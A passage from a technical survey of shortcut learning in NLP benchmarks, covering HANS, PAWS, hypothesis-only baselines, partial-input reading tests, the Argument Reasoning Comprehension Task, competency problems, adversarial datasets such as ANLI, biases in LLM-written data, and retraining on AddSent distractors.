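A model's failure on HANS would be weak evidence of a shortcut if people failed in the same way. McCoy and colleagues had crowdworkers and three linguists label part of the dataset. The linguists, who did not know about the project, labeled 97% of the examples correctly, and the crowdworkers 76%. Crowdworkers from the same website had scored 92% on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder for people than MNLI.

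The 76% also excludes the least careful workers. Each worker saw ten very easy check items, such as a sentence paired with itself, and McCoy and colleagues excluded anyone who got one wrong, which removed 105 of the 200 workers. Those excluded had spent 4.2 seconds on each item, compared with 8.9 seconds for the others.

But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of item, getting 75% of the entailment items right and 77% of the non-entailment items. If they had relied on shared words, they would have got nearly all the entailment items right and nearly all the others wrong, as the models did.

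This balance is an average over many templates, some of which are hard for people for reasons linguists know well. Several subsequence templates come from research on garden-path sentences, whose beginnings readers tend to misread. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", the actors seem to have presented the doctors until the reader reaches "arrived".

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people similar sentences one word at a time, at half a second per word. One was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question was whether the man hunted the deer. The sentence leaves this open, so the researchers counted "yes" as wrong. People answered 37% of such questions correctly, compared with 95% of simple questions about the same sentences. The 37% is an average that includes reordered sentences without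 the ambiguity. People also did worse when the noun was a likely object of the verb, as a deer is for hunting. HANS's plausibility control makes nearly every noun a likely object, which may make its items harder for people. But the word-by-word display prevented rereading, so people would probably do better with the sentences on a page.

People can also misread simpler sentences. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviewed 21 experimental studies of the idea that people read only as carefully as a task requires, and found mixed evidence. One of the original findings behind the idea is that people sometimes take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. Common sense favours the wrong reading there, but it favours neither reading in HANS, where a judge is as likely to help an actor as the reverse. BERT's 0% on passives and subject-object swaps is therefore harder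 to excuse than its failures on garden-path sentences.

A test's fairness depends on more than whether people can answer its items. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for a model to learn what the test demands. For example, to learn the logical operation "if A, then B" from examples in which A and B are each true or false, a model must see all four combinations. Otherwise, more than one rule fits the examples, and even a capable model cannot determine from them which rule is right.

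By this standard HANS is questionable. The control on verbs helps, but MNLI contains far more pairs that support the three heuristics than pairs that break them, and McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the training data. When they added HANS-like items to that data and retrained the models, most did very well. So the original scores are good evidence that these trained models misread sentences, but much weaker evidence that models with the same designs could not learn to read them.

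### Did the problem extend beyond HANS?

HANS's sentences are repetitive and sometimes strange ("The judge by the actor stopped the banker"), so the models might have relied less on shared words in ordinary sentences. Rajaee and colleagues tested this with SNLI, an older dataset with hypotheses written by crowdworkers. They sorted the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, then tested a BERT model trained on MNLI.

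When every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, BERT got 99.7% of the entailments right but only 13.3% of the non-entailments. One non-entailment has the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug". The failure therefore does not depend on HANS's templates.

Rajaee and colleagues also found that high overlap usually did not fool BERT unless it was complete. When the overlap was at least 80% but less than 100%, BERT classified 92.9% of the entailments and 83.0% of the other pairs correctly. One new word in the hypothesis, such as "women" in place of "men", was often enough for BERT to reject it. The bias was reversed when the overlap was above zero but below 20%, where BERT recognised 55.5% of the entailments and 96.7% of the other pairs. HANS covers only full overlap, so a model could score better on HANS and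 still reject valid conclusions because they use different words.

Naik and colleagues had already read 100 mistakes made by a leading MNLI model and attributed 29% of them to word overlap. In these, the model wrongly chose "entailment" where many words matched or "neutral" where few did. To test what happens when overlap falls, they then added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so it cannot change the label, but it adds words that the premise usually lacks. Human labels for a sample of these pairs agreed with the correct ones 91% of the time.

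The model with the highest original score fell from 74.2% to 47.2%, and five others lost about 10 to 20 points. Wrong "neutral" answers also became a larger share of every model's errors, rising from 35% to 86% for a model called InferSent. One would expect this if the models took low overlap as a sign that the premise and hypothesis were unrelated.

Overlap is probably not the whole explanation. Naik and colleagues also added the phrase to the premise five times in a row. This removed none of the words that the two sentences shared, yet the top model's accuracy still fell to 48.2%. The models in this study convert each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the filler may have interfered with that step.

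Another of their tests is closer to HANS. They replaced one word of a sentence with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and asked the models how the two versions relate. The correct label is contradiction. The six models scored between 6% and 36% on the familiar genres, and on average 86% of their errors were "entailment" answers. Unlike Rajaee and colleagues' BERT, these older models often accepted a hypothesis even when it contained a word that was not in the premise.

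*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found the same weakness in another task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but are not paraphrases. Such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs, a training set of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of them use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

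To make more such pairs, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that swaps words or names of the same type within a real sentence, and used a language model to discard results that sounded unnatural. Swapping mostly changes the meaning, so for sentences from Wikipedia they also used machine translation into German and back, which tends to change the word order but keep the meaning. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four of five human judges agreed. PAWS therefore has more natural sentences than HANS, and its labels are based on human judgments rather than templates alone.

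A BERT model trained on the Quora pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora questions and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from them. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have scored about 31%. BERT did barely better, and its mistakes included treating "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as the same question.

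## How could models answer without reading the whole question?

Researchers had to write new text to build AddSent and HANS, but a partial-input test reuses an existing dataset. Researchers remove something a reader would need and check whether a model can still answer. An NLI label describes how a premise and a hypothesis relate, so nobody should be able to infer it reliably from the hypothesis alone. If a model trained only on hypotheses clearly beats one that always gives the most common label, the hypotheses must contain clues to the labels.

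### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

Two groups ran this test in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that looks at which words and pairs of neighbouring words a text contains. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, cut the premise out of InferSent, a neural network designed for NLI. These are the accuracies, in percent:

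| Dataset | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A program that never sees the premise can therefore label two-thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI correctly.

The clues come from how people wrote the hypotheses. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis for each label, as they later did for MNLI. Workers do this quickly and fall into habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, since a sleeping person cannot be doing what the caption describes. Many of the photos show dogs, which probably explains why "cat" also signals a contradiction. For entailments, workers replaced "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with "animal",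 "instrument" or "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added details the caption left open, using words like "tall", "sad" and "favorite", or gave a purpose for the action.

The instructions given to SNLI's workers may have encouraged some of this. Their example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailment "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral hypothesis in which puppies were running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

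Most of these words are rare. Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction appears in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues. One is sentence length, because neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The three labels are equally common, so about 96% of the hypotheses that contain only premise words are entailments, and the word-overlap rule that HANS tests for is nearly always right when it applies.

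Even if a hypothesis contains cues to its label, NLI models that read both sentences may not use them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into an "easy" set, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" set, which it had not. They then tested models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that DIIN used the cues, though the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. A model that relied only on fastText's cues would have got every hard item wrong, so DIIN was apparently using the premise too, and its score on the full test reflected both.

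Deleting the easy items would not have solved the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailments and neutral items and becomes a new cue. They would also lose useful examples, such as the valid inference from "dog" to "animal".

Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, and on six of them the model without premises did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, where people were asked to write the hypotheses, but datasets built in other ways also contained clues to the label. In a dataset called FN+, many hypotheses came from a program that replaced one word of the premise. Bad replacements often produced bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar was a clue that the label was "not entailed".

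SPR is the most awkward case. Its hypotheses attribute properties to things, such as being sentient. Without the premise, the model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model with the premise was 80.6%. The hypothesis-only model could often just predict that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different kind of bias, since the model is using a regularity of the real world.

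### Reading tests with the question or passage missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the same idea to question answering. They gave each passage a random question, or each question a random passage, so that one half of the item was useless. Some of their results are below, as F1 scores for SQuAD and percentages correct for the rest:

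| Dataset | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Books Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Books Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Books Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills a gap in the twenty-first from ten options. For missing verbs, the model did slightly better without the story. In a related experiment, Kaushik and Lipton kept only the last of the twenty sentences, and accuracy on verbs fell from 48.8% to 45.0%. In Who-did-What, a model picks the name of a person missing from a news sentence, given another article about the same event. Without seeing the sentence, a model still picked the right name from an average of 3.5 options about half the time.

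The problem was also severe in bAbI, a set of twenty tasks whose stories and questions come from templates. Passage-only models scored above 50% on fourteen tasks. On one task, a question-only model scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full model.

CNN held up better, perhaps because its makers had replaced the names in the news stories with codes, so a model could not use what it had learned about particular people. SQuAD did best, and Kaushik and Lipton called it unusually carefully designed. Yet Jia and Liang had fooled all sixteen systems on SQuAD a year earlier. A dataset can pass a partial-input test and still let models score well without reading properly. A system that looks for the question's words in the paragraph needs both texts, so it can't use that shortcut when either one is missing. The same is true of word overlap in NLI.

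### How BERT nearly matched people at judging arguments

In 2019 BERT seemed to come close to human performance on a much harder task. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the task with about 2,000 arguments from the comment sections of news sites. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. The model has to choose the right warrant. The wrong one is worded similarly, but combined with the same reason it would support the opposite claim.

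Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on this task twenty times. Its best run scored 77.0%, compared with averages of 79.8% for people without training and 90.9% for people with training. In an earlier competition, only one system had exceeded 60%. BERT's median score was lower, at 71.2%, and in five runs it barely learned anything. Even so, the results surprised Niven and Kao, because BERT had only 1,210 training examples from which to learn how to use the knowledge the task requires. For example, explaining why people's freedom not to use Google would show that it is not a harmful monopoly requires some knowledge of search engines, web redirects and monopolies.

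They suspected cue words, and defined two measures of how useful one would be. A cue *applies* to an item if it occurs in exactly one of the two warrants. Its coverage is the share of items to which it applies, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is correct. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A model that always chose the warrant with "not", and tossed a coin when the word did not apply, would get

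$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$$

or 57% of all items. On the test items alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so the same strategy would score about 52% there. This one word cannot explain 77%. But Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", and BERT could combine them. It relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and had apparently learned when to ignore it.

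When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run scored 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added both gains to the warrant-only score, got 77%, and concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's performance. This sum is unreliable because it uses the luckiest runs, and adding the claim lowered the median score from 67.5% to 50.3% even though it raised the best one.

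Their other experiment is more convincing. They made a second copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. In simplified wording, the Google item becomes:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is one |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't send users to Google | Every rival sends users to Google |
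| Wrong warrant | Every rival sends users to Google | Rival search engines don't send users to Google |

A model that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times, so it gets one item right and the other wrong. It scores exactly 50%, whatever words it relies on. A model that follows the argument should switch its answer when the claim changes.

BERT trained on the original arguments averaged 50.4% on the combined set, with a best run of 53.3%. When Niven and Kao included negated items in training, accuracy rose above chance, but they attribute this to new cues in how claims and warrants are paired. They conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of the models they trained, but it doesn't rule out that BERT could have learned more from a larger dataset without the cues.

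### Should any single word predict the answer?

"Nobody" in an NLI hypothesis is an obvious giveaway, but most words are less clear-cut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict rule. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label. For a word $x_i$ and a set of possible labels $Y$, each label $y$ should be equally likely:

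$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

They apply this even to "amazing" in a film review. The word usually signals praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not decide from that word alone. They call a task that satisfies the rule a competency problem.

To find violations, they use a standard statistical test. Suppose a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences have a particular label. If $p_0$ is the share expected without any bias, then

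$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

SNLI has three labels, so $p_0 = 1/3$. If a word occurs 90 times, 40% of them in contradictions, the numerator is $0.400 - 0.333 = 0.067$, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.222/90} = 0.050$, and $z$ is about 1.3. Gardner and colleagues were testing 28,000 words, some of which would look biased by luck, so they set a cautious threshold. The threshold is a $z$ of roughly 5, so this word passes. If the word occurred 9,000 times, still 40% of them in contradictions, $z$ would be ten times as large, about 13, and the word would fail.

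For comparison, Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions, which gives a $z$ of about 10. A very common word with a slight bias can provide stronger evidence of a flawed dataset than a rare word that always appears with the same label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest $z$ for neutral and "there" had the highest for entailment, but a search for the most extreme percentages would have missed them.

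Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a writer discards a fraction $r$ of the items in which a word appears with the "wrong" one. For every item kept with the favoured label, $1 - r$ items remain with the other, so the favoured label's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the writer discards one such item in five, the share stays at 56% no matter how large the dataset grows. A larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but writers who read the same instructions may share habits.

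Even slight biases seem to affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, the probability it assigned to contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for the fifty words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the fifty with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, however, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

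A serious objection to the rule is that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place and also removes useful associations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a tiny training set for judging sentiment, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would still leave shortcuts in longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They add that readers need default assumptions. For example, a model that had never learned that people are usually happy to receive a gift would understand less.

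Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule puts very different words in the same category. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". The sentence is still praise if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". Only "pizza" is a cue that researchers should worry about, and telling the two apart requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that words like "amazing", which do affect the label, are the more common kind in language tasks.

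The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a program that only has to sort reviews, but want to control for it when the aim is to test understanding. Their rule makes more sense for tests than for all of a model's training data. It also works better for flagging possible shortcuts than for defining them, since a person can use the statistics to find a suspicious word and then judge whether it matters. Negation remains difficult on either view. Adding "not" can turn an entailment into a contradiction, and Eisenstein concedes that his criterion gives no reason to treat it differently from "amazing".

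### Writing items to fool a model

Another response was to use a model to identify items that were too easy. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI*. A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit them, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. A hypothesis with a familiar cue would usually lead the model to the right answer, so it was unlikely to end up in the test set, which contains only checked items that the model had got wrong.

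After each round, the researchers trained a stronger opponent on the items collected so far:

| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Training items | Items that fooled it and passed checking | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 and a fact-checking dataset | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
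| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

In the last two rounds, the program picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each turn, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The researchers also reserved some workers for the test set, to prevent a model from learning those workers' writing habits in training.

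The successful items often required an inference from outside knowledge. In one, a crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto a rugby field, and the hypothesis is that the crowd believed it knew the goose's name. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

ANLI was better at removing old cues than at avoiding new ones. A RoBERTa model trained on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, no better than chance. When Nie and colleagues also trained it on ANLI's hypotheses, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. They acknowledge that some bias remains, for instance because people still tend to use negation in contradictions. The same model scored about 60% on MNLI, so ANLI is an improvement. But RoBERTa with the passages scored only 48.9% and 44.4% on the last two rounds, barely above its scores without them. The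 researchers explain that these items were too hard for the models of the time. They point out that a model trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MNLI, so it must have learned something from the training data.

These scores are hard to interpret because of how ANLI's creators selected its items. BERT scores exactly zero on round 1 because the test set contains only items that BERT got wrong. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that one could build such a set against any model that ever makes a mistake, and that similar models would also do badly on it. People disagree about some NLI labels, so one could even build such a set against a careful person by collecting only the items on which that person differs from the majority. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability, and criticises papers that cited ANLI as proof that language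 models ignore negation.

A model's score on ANLI depends heavily on whether the workers were trying to fool that model. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI, at about 91% to 86%. But on ANLI's round 3, the RoBERTa models that the workers had been trying to fool scored 20.4%, while a BERT model trained on nearly the same data scored 33.4%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this more systematically with a related method. They automatically deleted the items that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 models. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, and no model scored above 45% on MNLI after the strongest had filtered it. But the ranking of the models changed depending on which one was used as the filter, and human labelers had disagreed on an unusually large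 share of the remaining items. Their smaller experiments on ANLI also suggested that the dataset puts its target model at a special disadvantage.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) acknowledges the problems that led to adversarial datasets but recommends fixing ordinary tests directly, with consistent labels and better coverage of the language. ANLI is still useful as a large set of inference items on which the shortcuts models learn from MNLI do not help. Its scores are more informative for later models that differ from BERT and RoBERTa, because its items were chosen to defeat those two.

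### Do language models write cleaner items?

Datasets written by language models can be even easier to answer from part of the question than those written by hurried crowdworkers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, reached 72% accuracy on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the model-written data.

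The models reused their own stock phrases more than human writers did. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting the people in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of 133,629 pairs made with GPT-4, and roughly a third of its contradictions mention swimming. Mistral tended to have people "sitting on a bench". A simple classifier using ten well-chosen words labelled over 60% of each model's data correctly. On the human-written SNLI, a ten-word classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

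Some of the cues were the same as those in the human-written data. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's data (88%) than on SNLI itself. The models do not seem to have copied SNLI, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions. The instructions probably played a part again, since "catch", from the example about the puppies and the stick, became one of the words that predicted the neutral label in Llama's data.

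Bad labels don't explain this either, at least for GPT-4. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of its pairs by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. Each sentence about a swimming pool may be a valid contradiction, and the cue exists only because there are so many of them. The three models date from 2023, and the researchers deliberately did not filter the output, so newer models with better instructions may do better. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote most of the test pairs in a 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. All eight large models in that study handled missing nouns better on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid MNLI's cues.

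## Why do models learn shortcuts, and does training on the traps remove them?

Training does little to stop a model from relying on a cue that rarely fails in the dataset. Several groups have tried to fix this by adding more training examples where the cue fails, both for distractor sentences and for word overlap.

### A rule with few exceptions

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for cases that support or contradict the three HANS heuristics. The counts for each heuristic include those for the narrower ones below it:

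| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule make up 0.07% of the training data, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. BERT gets about 16% of MNLI's test pairs wrong, so these exceptions are a tiny part of what it has left to learn.

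The training procedure actually minimises a quantity called the loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. If $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of pair $i$, the average loss over $N$ pairs is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose a model labels full-overlap pairs without reading them, always giving "entailment" a probability of 89%. If we treat the other two labels as one, its average loss on those 2,419 pairs is $-(0.89 \ln 0.89 + 0.11 \ln 0.11)$, or about 0.35. Those pairs are only 0.6% of the data, so replacing the rule with perfect reading would lower the overall loss by about 0.002. By comparison, a model that guesses evenly among the three labels starts with a loss of 1.10.

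This incentive is even smaller than the 261 exceptions suggest, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with the negation shortcut that McCoy and Linzen had already found. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues suspect that the shortage comes from the way crowdworkers write hypotheses and that other crowdsourced NLI datasets have the same shortage.

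McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably knew enough grammar to tell who did what to whom, but had not learned from MNLI how to apply that knowledge to inference. An earlier study had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object. The design of a model still matters somewhat, since the tree-based SPINN did better than ESIM on some items with the same training data.

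### The same training can produce different shortcuts

If a shortcut and careful reading do almost equally well in training, chance may decide which one a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the role of chance by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained BERT and the same data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

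All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of its pairs on average. Their accuracies on HANS's non-entailment items, in percent, varied far more:

| Non-entailment items | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Conjunctions | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passives | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All lexical overlap items | 5 | 55 | 28 |
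| All subsequence items | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| All constituent items | 3 | 24 | 13 |

The 0% on subject-object swaps in the original HANS experiment was partly bad luck, since the 100 models averaged 19%. Bad luck doesn't explain the 0% on passives, where the best of the 100 models scored only 4%.

The researchers suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this idea using the same 100 models. The weights of a model are a long list of numbers, $\theta$, so it is possible to blend two models $A$ and $B$:

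$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes gradually from $B$ into $A$. If the two models learned similar solutions, the blends should do about as well on MNLI as the originals. Otherwise, the loss may rise along the way.

Juneja and colleagues found such a ridge between the models that did best on the lexical overlap items and those that did worst, but usually not within either group. The models in the smaller of two clusters behaved as if sentences were unordered sets of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure but tended to rely on the constituent heuristic. A good score on subject-object swaps could therefore mean a model had learned a different shortcut.

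Models trained on the Quora paraphrase data formed similar clusters. With more training, some models near the boundary moved from the worse cluster to the better one, while those near the centre of the worse cluster became more firmly stuck there.

### Pretraining makes rare exceptions count for more

Pretrained models do better on HANS than models that start from random weights. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned five models on MNLI, each with five random seeds. These are their average accuracies, in percent, with chance at 50% on HANS:

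| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base design, random start | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Pretraining might have made the models resistant to the shortcut in general, or it might have helped them learn more from MNLI's few exceptions. Tu and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing those exceptions, starting with the non-entailment pairs that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more pairs, and with 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did little harm.

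This is good evidence that the models' advantage depended on exceptions in the fine-tuning data, though those exceptions need not look exactly like HANS items. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap and McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. But removing 6.4% means removing well over 10,000 pairs, so the models also seem to have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

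The models also learned the exceptions late. BERT's overall accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap kept improving until about the tenth. Training for up to 20 passes is the main reason Tu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% for the earlier BERT-base. Researchers who stop training when overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early. This late improvement is consistent with Juneja and colleagues' finding that some runs get stuck, because average accuracy over several runs can rise even if one run does not improve.

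Pretraining helped much less on PAWS, the paraphrase test made by swapping words. BERT-base scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without it, and the best model, RoBERTa-base, reached only 42.6%. The Quora training data contain 247 comparable exceptions, so the number of exceptions alone may not explain why the results differ from those on HANS. PAWS pairs are also harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words rather than 9.2, and have more complex grammar.

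A few hundred examples can still matter a lot. Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 exceptions from the 364,000 Quora pairs, the score dropped to 38.2%. When they removed 228 random pairs instead, it dropped only to 44.3%.

### Retraining on distractor sentences

Jia and Liang tried adding the traps to the training data. They generated a distractor for each SQuAD training question with AddSent's program, leaving out the crowdworkers' corrections because of the cost. They then trained the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered items together. For comparison, they trained another copy on the original items alone.

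At first the cure seemed to work, since the retrained model lost little when AddSent added its sentence. To see what the model had learned, Jia and Liang wrote a variant called AddSentMod with two superficial changes. It put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and it used different fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaced "Jeff Dean" as the fake person. The F1 scores were:

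| Test | Trained on original items | Trained with AddSent items too |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. These new shortcuts replaced some of its reliance on the old one because they worked well in the new training data, where the distractor was always the last sentence of an altered paragraph.

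Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to make those new shortcuts useless. They inserted each distractor at a random point in the paragraph, so a model could no longer tell from its position which sentence to ignore. They also replaced the fixed list of fake answers with random answers of the same type from other SQuAD questions, so a fake city could be any city that appeared as an answer in the training set.

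They used a stronger model than Jia and Liang's, a version of BiDAF with ELMo word representations and a further component for linking parts of the paragraph. Altered items made up 20% of the training data. These are the F1 scores, where "front" and "random" refer to AddSent distractors in those positions:

| Training data | Original | AddSent (end) | Front | Random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
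| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent items | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied items | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training on varied distractors raised the AddSentMod score to 77.1, about 30 points higher than training on ordinary AddSent items did. The model scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent itself, where ignoring the last sentence had helped.

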